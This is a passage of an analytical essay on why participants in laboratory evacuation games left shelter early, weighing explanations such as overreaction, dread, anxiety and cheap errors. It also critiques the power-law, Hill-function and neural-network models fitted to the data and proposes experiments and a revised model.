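*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the "hot stove effect", in which learning can make people look averse to risk. Suppose a restaurant serves one bad meal in ten. A diner whose first meal is bad never returns to discover that the food is usually good, while one whose first meal is good goes back and eventually learns about the bad ones. Some people therefore undervalue the restaurant permanently, but those who overvalue it don't do so for long. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes the same trap, in which people avoid something they wrongly think is bad and so never get the evidence that would correct them.

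The UCSB participants were not in quite this position, because they saw how every trial ended even if they left at the first step. But when they left at once, they never found out whether they would have clicked in time. Someone caught at home by a sudden jump might go on believing they were too slow, because they never tried waiting again.

The hot stove effect and De Lara's model both predict lasting avoidance. In the model, a walker who starts avoiding the grass never goes back to it. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe extreme variations from one trial to the next, which suggests that people gave too much weight to the most recent trial.

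Suppose a person believes they have a 20% chance of missing the moment, and after each trial they move that belief halfway toward what just happened. After being caught at home, they raise it to 60%, above the limit of 56%, so they leave at once on the next trial. If that trial passes without a sudden jump, they lower it to 30% and wait again. This person leaves early for one trial after each time they are caught, which is roughly what the researchers saw, though that pattern still needs a proper test.

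### Wanting the wait to be over

Watching the screen takes effort, and a participant who left at step 1 could stop paying attention for the rest of the trial, which might last 30 seconds. In the small example, leaving early loses half a point, less than 0.1% of the average participant's final score of 763. Someone who won't watch anyway has only a one-off choice, and at a P of 0.4 the one-off rule is to leave. Leaving early to rest could therefore be reasonable.

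If the effort of paying attention were the main reason people left early, early exits should have become more common as they tired. But people waited longer on repeated paths in the 2012 study, which points the other way. Neither UCSB team measured effort or attention during the wait. A tired participant could also have looked away and looked back for the last few steps of the window, although they would have had to keep track of the time.

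The wait may also be unpleasant in itself. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) gave people choices between electric shocks that differed in number and timing, with delays of up to about 15 minutes. Someone who cared only about the number of shocks would always choose fewer. The 33 people who found the shocks unpleasant chose more shocks about a third of the time because, overall, they preferred to get the pain over with. Eight always chose the earlier shocks. Among the other 25, the preference for early pain grew with the delay in 12 people, while 7 ignored the delay and 4 leaned toward putting the pain off.

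Leaving home in the evacuation game similarly replaces a possible loss of anything from 0 to 10 points with a loss of 2 or 6, so the player no longer has to fear losing all 10. Dread could make an early exit worthwhile if ten seconds of it felt worse than losing half a point. But losing points is much milder than an electric shock, and participants who left still had to wait to learn whether the disaster would strike. Story and colleagues also found that describing the outcomes as relief from a higher level of shock weakened the preference for early pain. The UCSB researchers deliberately presented the stakes as losses, so if dread mattered, describing the same outcomes as points won should have reduced early exits.

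Anxious people seem to be especially quick to escape when they have time to think. In the computer game in *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety* (Fung, Qi and colleagues, 2019), predators approached slowly and then switched to a fast attack, some early and others late. Players with higher trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, fled earlier from the predators that switched late. Anxiety made no difference with those that switched early, which left little time to think. The safe window resembles the late-switching predators. Sporrer and colleagues also found that fearful participants fled earlier, but they measured fearfulness together with sex and fear of spiders. The three jointly explained 27% of the differences between people in one experiment and 40% in the other.

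Anxiety could make people leave early in at least two ways. It could make them hurry without changing how they value the outcomes. In *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion*, participants under threat of an electric shock decided faster whether to accept a gamble, but they did not become more averse to losses. Anxiety could also make waiting look less useful. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) found that, among 985 people, those with more bodily symptoms of anxiety underestimated uncertainty and did less to reduce it. Someone who underestimates how much P can still change will see little point in watching it.

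The UCSB studies give little evidence about anxiety. The students in the 2012 experiment scored well below the norm for their age on neuroticism, the personality trait closest to anxiety, so anxious exits may have been rarer among them than in the general population. For the 2015 participants, Nguyen and colleagues also calculated each person's general readiness to leave from Facebook likes and demographic details instead of from the person's choices. This version of their network predicted 84.2% of decisions correctly, against 85.0% for the version based on choices. Lasting traits that shape when people leave might explain this result, but the network was trained and tested on the same 50 people, so it could also have identified individuals by their unusual sets of likes.

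### Errors too cheap to correct

People may also leave early because the mistake hardly matters. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments on a problem like the financial adviser's, in which pieces of evidence appeared one at a time and a slow answer left less time for later questions. The researchers calculated the best decision boundary, the amount of evidence at which a person should stop and answer, and how much a person would lose by setting the boundary too high or too low.

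Participants changed their boundaries roughly as the theory recommends, but with systematic errors. Many demanded less evidence as a question went on, even when the best boundary stayed constant. Those who chose the wrong boundary tended to err in the direction that lost them little. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure about the task allow for their own mistakes in this way.

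In the evacuation game, leaving too early is a smaller mistake than staying home at a high likelihood, so a participant who was unsure what to do could reasonably lean toward going. Participants would also have struggled to learn from their scores that waiting was better. In the small example, someone who leaves at once keeps 8 or 4 points, 6.4 on average, while someone who waits keeps 10, 8 or 4, 6.9 on average. Single results vary so much that a person would have to try each policy about 160 times before the difference between the averages was twice its standard error, and the 2015 session had only 16 individual trials with a bed for everyone.

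Low stakes are a better explanation for why people keep making this mistake than for when they make it. Step 10 is as safe as step 1, so people who didn't care when they left should have left at times spread across the window. The cluster of exits in the first few steps needs a further cause, such as habit, a recent fright or the wish to stop watching.

### An experiment that could tell these causes apart

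The UCSB data are not enough to choose between these explanations, because the trials mixed too many conditions and every participant faced them in the same order. A new experiment could give each participant their own randomly drawn disasters, pay a fixed amount per point and randomly assign people to different versions of the game. One group would play the 2015 individual trials as they were, including those with 5 beds, for which simulated rivals would compete. Each of the other groups would play with one change, and the researchers would compare how often each group left early in the trials with a bed for everyone.

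| Change to the game | Early exits should fall if the cause is |
|---|---|
| The trial pauses at step 18 and asks each person at home whether to leave | Fear of missing the moment |
| A paid quiz checks that each person understands the safe window | Misreading the window |
| No trials have 5 or 25 beds, and practice has no button for returning home | Habit |
| Every trial with a bed for everyone follows a trial that ended in a miss | Overreaction to the last disaster |
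| Everyone must answer questions about the screen until the trial ends | The effort of watching |
| Points are worth ten times as much money | Cheap errors |

If dread is the main cause of early exits, people should also leave early more often when the stakes are higher, because they would have more to fear.

If 10% of people leave early in the standard game and a change halves that, researchers would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person more trials would help only a little if the same few people leave early every time. Several causes may also operate at once, in which case each change would remove only part of the opening burst of exits. Adding an eighth group, with every change except the higher stakes, would let researchers measure how many early exits remain without any of the suspected causes, and would bring the total to about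 3,400 people.

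## How should these departures change models of decision-making?

Engineers who plan evacuations need a rule for when people leave home, even if psychologists disagree about why some leave early. Many of them use agent-based simulations, which are computer models that track each person separately. According to Carlson and colleagues, such models typically have people decide at random, choose optimally, or act once some quantity passes a threshold.

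These assumptions can produce very different traffic. Suppose 50 people have a bed each and P stays at 0.6 throughout the safe window. Optimal agents all wait and leave together at the last safe moment. Agents with a threshold of 0.65, the average likelihood at which people left in the 2015 individual trials, never leave. Agents with a threshold of 0.6 all leave in the first step. Agents who follow the curve fitted to the 2015 participants leave a few at a time, and 34 of the 50 have left by the time the window closes.

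Optimal agents are still useful for finding the limits of a plan. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2011 study that computed the best routes and clearing times for a wildfire evacuation, assuming that everyone acts optimally. They call the result unrealistic but useful as an upper bound on success. If optimal evacuees can't get out in time, real ones won't either, and the town needs another road.

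The bound holds only if the simulation computes the best plan for the whole community. In the example, each agent chose the best moment for one person travelling alone. If the road carries five people per step, a crowd that sets out at step 18 needs ten steps to leave, and most of them will still be waiting once the disaster can strike. A planner would start sending people at about step 10.

Researchers have begun to replace these assumptions in models of wildfire evacuation. *A Provisional Conceptual Model of Human Behavior* (Folk, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2019) organises the factors that affect people's response, such as warning signs, family responsibilities and past experience, as a first step toward including them in evacuation models. Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* describes machine-learning models that simulate how people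 behaved in California's 2019 Tick fire.

### The models fitted to the two experiments

For the 2012 experiment, Carlson and colleagues used a Hill function, an S-shaped curve from biochemistry:

evacuation rate = Λ × Pⁿ / (Pⁿ + kⁿ)

Λ is the maximum rate, k is the likelihood at which the rate reaches half its maximum, and n sets how sharply the curve rises around k. With a very large n, the curve is almost a threshold. The fitted n was 9.3, so the rate rises steeply but doesn't jump.

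The researchers let k depend on the number of beds and Λ on the time condition. The fit gave k = 0.60 + 0.002 × beds, along with the maximum rates given earlier (0.07, 0.37 and 0.13 per second). With 50 beds, these values imply the following chances of leaving in one second:

| Strike likelihood P | Uncertain end, first 30 seconds | Uncertain end, after 30 seconds | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
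| 0.6 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 18.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 28.7% | 10.1% |

Carlson and colleagues let k vary with the number of beds because they expected the best threshold to fall from just below 1.0 to just above 0.5 as beds became scarce. The fitted k was only 0.08 lower with 10 beds than with 50, about a sixth of the expected fall.

The six-parameter model reproduced most of the 47 runs well. To check for overfitting, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting each run from a model fitted to the other 46, and the predictions hardly changed. The model's main weakness is that it applies the same curve at second 5 as at second 59 in runs with a fixed end. If P stayed at 0.7, it would predict that 87% of people had left after 30 seconds, although with a bed for everyone they should all wait until the end.

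Schlesinger and colleagues modeled decisions in the 2015 experiment with the same two-parameter power law that defines their benchmark policies. In the sixteen individual trials with 50 beds, the predicted number of people in the shelter at each time step had a root-mean-square error of 6.8 (this measure gives large misses extra weight). The error in cross-validation was 7.1.

Even a correct model would make some errors because it predicts only probabilities. If 50 people decide independently and each has probability F of having left, the number who have left varies with a standard deviation of √(50F(1 − F)), which is at most about 3.5. The actual error is almost twice that, so much of it must come from something the model leaves out.

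The power law did worse with 25 beds, where the error was 8.9 people. Schlesinger and colleagues made the exponent b proportional to the number of beds, and the fit to the 25-bed trials gave b = 4.5. The same formula implies b = 9.0 for 50 beds, but the direct fit gave 5.4. The estimate from the 25-bed trials is so uncertain that the two values of b for 50 beds may be compatible, but using the formula for other shelter sizes would be risky.

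Nguyen and colleagues call their model of the same session a neural network. It is essentially a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it on 111 trials and tested it on 17 others, and they added inputs in stages:

| Version of the model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, free beds, group size and voting rule | 75.1% |
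| With a correction for reaction delay | 78.0% |
| With recent changes in likelihood and free beds, and total beds | 80.2% |
| With one number per participant for readiness to leave | 85.0% |

The second row differs from the others because the correction changed the data, moving some recorded exits back by one step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing exits that were hard to explain.

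These percentages also need a baseline, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report. Because people stay home in most steps, the researchers kept at most the ten steps before each exit and counted the exit twice. For someone who left at step 11 or later, a model that always predicted "stay" would be right in 10 cases out of 12, or 83%. For someone who left at step 1, it would always be wrong. That model's overall score depends on how many people left early, and without that figure it is hard to tell how good 75.1% is. The gains from later additions are more informative.

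The power law's error of 6.8 people also can't be compared with the network's 85%, because the error is in the number of people who have left by each step, while the 85% measures how well the network predicts individual choices.

### Where the models go wrong

The power law predicts too few exits in the first ten steps, too many between steps 10 and 35, and too few after that. Differences in how readily people leave would produce the first of these errors. Suppose 10 of 50 people each have a 20% chance of leaving in each step, and the other 40 have a 1% chance. Over 40 steps, about 23 leave. A model that gives everyone the same chance would estimate it at 1.7% per step and predict 4 exits in the first five steps, when the true number is about 9.

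The later errors look more like an effect of the clock. Those who remain hold back while the window is open, then go more readily as it nears its end. The 2012 data showed an abrupt change of this kind at 30 seconds, so Carlson and colleagues needed separate maximum rates. Neither 2015 model uses the clock as an input, so each makes the same prediction at step 5 and step 45 if everything else is equal.

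The network also failed to predict some people leaving in the opening steps of trials 82 and 95. It has a number for each participant's general readiness to leave, but because that number is the same in every trial, it can't explain why someone left early in one trial and not another. A reaction to the previous trial could explain it, but none of the models carries anything over from one trial to the next.

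The network's largest errors came in trials 81 and 93, where groups of 25 decided by majority vote. It predicted the right number of evacuations but timed them nine steps too early in one trial and six in the other. Such a group moves only when the thirteenth person clicks, so small errors in predicting individuals can change when all 25 leave.

### Start from the optimum or from the data?

One way to model these departures is to keep the assumption that people optimise, but add the limits under which they make decisions. The best-known version, *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), proposes understanding human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. The modeller describes the problem, specifies the resources that thinking uses, and works out the best strategy given those demands. If people behave differently, the modeller revises the assumed limits and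 tries again.

One common way to represent the cost is to charge people for departing from a habit. As *Decision, Inference, and Information* explains, trading expected reward against such a cost gives policies in which people choose by chance, with better actions more likely. For evacuation the result is

chance of leaving = he^(βd) / (he^(βd) + 1 − h),

where h is the habitual chance of leaving in a step, d is the number of points by which leaving beats staying, and β measures how easily the person overrides the habit. A very large β gives the optimal policy, and β = 0 gives pure habit.

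At the last choice in a 2015 trial, d is 6P − 2. With the invented values h = 2% and β = 2, the chance of leaving is then 4% at a P of 0.4, 33% at 0.6 and 85% at 0.8. These values and the loss table produce a steep, smooth curve much like the ones fitted to people. The model also produces some early exits. In the small example where waiting is worth half a point, d is −0.5 at the start and the chance of leaving is 0.7% per step. But nothing in the model bunches those exits in the first few steps, as people did.

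The best argument for this approach is that it makes predictions for new situations. If staying home through a strike lost 20 points instead of 10, d at the last choice would be 16P − 2, and the predicted chance of leaving at a P of 0.4 would rise from 4% to 99%. The power law has no term for points, so it predicts no change until it is refitted to new data. Planners need such predictions to know how people would respond to a more destructive storm.

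The evidence is against that prediction, however. Nguyen and colleagues report that the loss tables had little effect in 2012, and Tan and Basten's students barely changed their threshold when the loss from a breakdown grew. A modeller could reply that studying a loss table takes effort, so people with limited attention may sensibly ignore it. That may be true, but the modeller would be adding a limit because the first prediction failed, and could probably do the same after any failure.

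Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object to this kind of after-the-fact adjustment in Bayesian models of the mind. They also argue that using probabilities does not make a model rational or optimal. In an earlier reply to other critics, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) said that most Bayesian modellers use the models as a method and seldom claim that people are optimal. They agreed that modellers who do make that claim need strong constraints on their assumptions.

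For the evacuation game, a modeller could get such constraints by measuring participants' limits separately. A quiz could show whether they remembered the loss table, and a clicking test could show how fast they react. The modeller would then have to use those measurements instead of choosing whatever limits fit participants' exits. Outside the laboratory, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine to analyse a large set of online games and found that players' thinking time reflects both the benefit of thinking and the drawback of using up time.

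Another objection concerns how people could have come to use their limited resources so well. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that resource rationality leaves evolution to find a good strategy for a limited mind, and proves that this search is intractable, meaning that no feasible procedure solves it in general. In their reply to commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a methodological advance for studying how thinking works, why it differs between people and how it could improve. Such a method can be useful even if people are not perfectly adapted.

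Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rationality as a method but not as a standard for how people ought to reason. This distinction matters for early exits because a model could reproduce them by assuming that watching the screen is unpleasant enough, but that would not establish that leaving early was the right decision. The modeller would still need evidence that watching was that unpleasant.

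The other approach is to use the data to choose the model. *Bayesian models of cognition revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two uses of Bayesian models. Most researchers use them as a standard of optimal reasoning against which to judge people. They can also use them to describe people, estimating beliefs from behaviour without claiming that those beliefs are rational. Wang, Wu and Wu's analysis of the urn task comes close to this, because it estimates the chance of a switch that people's answers implied. A modeller could similarly estimate how likely each evacuation participant thought they were to miss the moment, and how much that belief changed after a bad trial.

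Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison made a related argument about perception in 2018. After reviewing many kinds of suboptimal judgement, they urged researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that work across many tasks. The 2015 experiment gives a strong case for this approach. The published Bayesian learner doesn't use the points when it updates and has no option to wait until the safe window ends, so it is hard to interpret how far a person's behaviour departs from it.

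A model with freely estimated beliefs can fit almost any behavior. If a participant leaves at step 1, the model could fit that trial equally well by attributing the choice to a belief that the window is unsafe, a belief that they will click too late, or a habit. Without a theory of which beliefs are plausible, the model would also be little help in predicting decisions in a new storm.

The two approaches can be combined. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* assumes that people form beliefs by Bayes' rule and varies four other features. It tests three decision rules and includes or omits each of sensory noise, errors in the remembered prior, and occasional lapses. Comparing the resulting 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 models with people's choices shows which features are needed. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends the same design because it can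 distinguish a wrong strategy from a sound strategy carried out imprecisely, which studies that only show people fall short of the optimum cannot do.

### When the benchmark knows too much

Before adding errors to a model, researchers should check that the benchmark is computed for the same problem people face. Acuña and Schrater showed how much this can matter. Sixteen volunteers played 32 games, each with an average of 48 choices between two slot machines. The machines were independent in one set of games and coupled in the other, so that whenever one would pay, the other would not. Nobody told the players which set was which.

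A player who knows the machines are independent should sometimes try the less familiar one, because that is the only way to learn how good it is. In a coupled game, each result from one machine also reveals what the other would have done, so this exploration is pointless. Someone who isn't sure which game they are in should therefore explore less than someone who knows the machines are independent, and an observer who assumes independence will see that as a mistake.

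A player can use the results to judge whether the machines are more likely to be independent or coupled. Suppose a player tries each of two machines four times and wins every time. If every payout rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance of these results is 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04 for independent machines. For coupled machines, four wins on one count as four losses on the other, and the chance is 0.0016. A player who began undecided should now be 96% sure that the machines are independent. If one machine had won four times and the other had lost four times, the player should be 74% sure that they were coupled.

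A model that learned the structure in this way predicted people's choices better than models that assumed either structure from the start. It accounted for most of the choices that looked like too little exploration but did poorly on those that looked like too much. No model explained 9.4% of the data, mostly cases where people stuck with the worse machine despite the evidence. Acuña and Schrater suggest that limited memory, or a belief that the machines change over time, may be responsible.

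The evacuation participants also had to work out the structure of their task, which could include whether strikes come in runs. Suppose a participant initially thinks it equally likely that trials are independent or that each outcome repeats the last one 70% of the time. If 8 of the 15 transitions between practice trials are repeats, the probability they give the second possibility should fall to 29%. After 50 transitions with equal numbers of repeats and changes, it should be close to 1%.

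A structure learner should therefore stop reacting to the last disaster fairly early in the session. The examples from trials 82 and 95 came late, but two trials are only weak evidence against this explanation. Even a belief in runs would not justify leaving in the safe window, because the argument about Ann and Bob doesn't depend on what a person believes about the threat.

### What prediction without explanation is worth

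People do not always use the rule that earns the most. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, gave 258 people two decks of cards whose chances of paying out changed over time. People's choices fitted a rule from studies of foraging animals, in which a person tracks only the deck in use and switches when its value falls below a threshold. This rule is simpler and fitted better than comparing the values of the two decks, which is what most models of such tasks assume people do. In a statistical test, only 3 participants clearly compared the decks.

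Simulated players who compared the decks chose the better one an average of 18 percentage points more often than those who did not. A researcher who assumed that people use the better strategy would therefore have chosen the model that describes them less accurately. Evacuees may similarly ask whether home has become too dangerous without considering how useful another few seconds of news would be, though the UCSB researchers did not test this.

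Researchers can go further and train a very large model on human choices without first specifying a strategy. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues built Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, by further training a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Researchers at Zhejiang University then reported that when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often still gave the original answers. It may therefore have learned regularities in the experiments without using the instructions as a person would.

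A model like this can show how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If it predicts exits from home much better than the power law does on the same data, there may be a simple pattern still to find. If the two do equally well, the remaining variation may be chance. The person-specific numbers in the 2015 network play a similar role on a small scale. They improve its predictions, so lasting differences between people matter, but they don't explain those differences or help predict the behaviour of someone who wasn't in the data.

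### A model of the 2015 task

A modeller of the 2015 task should start with a rate of leaving that rises with P, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. At any given P, the rate should be lower in the safe window than after it. Each simulated person should get their own readiness to leave, drawn from the range seen in the data, so that the model can also represent people who were not in the experiment.

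The model also needs a separate chance of leaving in the first step or two, regardless of the likelihood P. That chance should rise after a trial in which the threat hit while the person was at home, and then fade. With 5 beds, competition for a place should largely replace the response to P. In group trials, the model should first simulate each member's click and then apply the voting rule. The model can leave out the recent trend in P at first, because adding it along with other inputs improved the network's accuracy by only 2.2 points.

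The effect of the changes to timing can be seen by comparing three versions of a model in which P is 0.4 for 20 steps, 0.6 for 10 and 0.8 for 5, and there are 50 beds. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone is alike. The first version uses only the fitted power law. The second adds a 10% chance of leaving at step 1 and cuts the rate in the safe window to a fifth, roughly the ratio found in 2012. The third raises the chance of leaving at step 1 to 20%, as might happen after a trial that caught many people at home.

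| People gone by | Power law alone | With early leavers and a clock | The same, after a bad trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Step 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Step 20 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Step 30 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| Step 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The first two versions agree almost exactly from step 20 onward, so a modeller who checked only the final totals could not tell them apart. But in the first, a few people leave at random throughout the window, while in the second, a small group leaves at once and nearly everyone else waits.

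Some of these additions may be unnecessary. With five optional parts (the clock, early leavers, memory of the last trial, personal differences and trends), there are 32 possible versions of the model. Researchers could fit each version to 40 of the participants, use it to predict the other 10, and repeat this with different groups of 10. Cross-validation in the published work left out trials but not people. The probability that a model assigned to what each person did would be a fairer score than the percentage of correct predictions, and it doesn't require artificially balancing the steps in which people stayed against those in which they left.

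Modelers could then use the optimal policy to measure how much each departure from it matters. In the example, the five people who leave at step 1 lose at most 1.2 points each on average, or 6 in total. The five still at home at the end, when P is 0.8, lose 2.8 points each on average compared with leaving, or 14 in total. When there is room for everyone, a planner would gain more by persuading the last few to leave than by holding back the first few.
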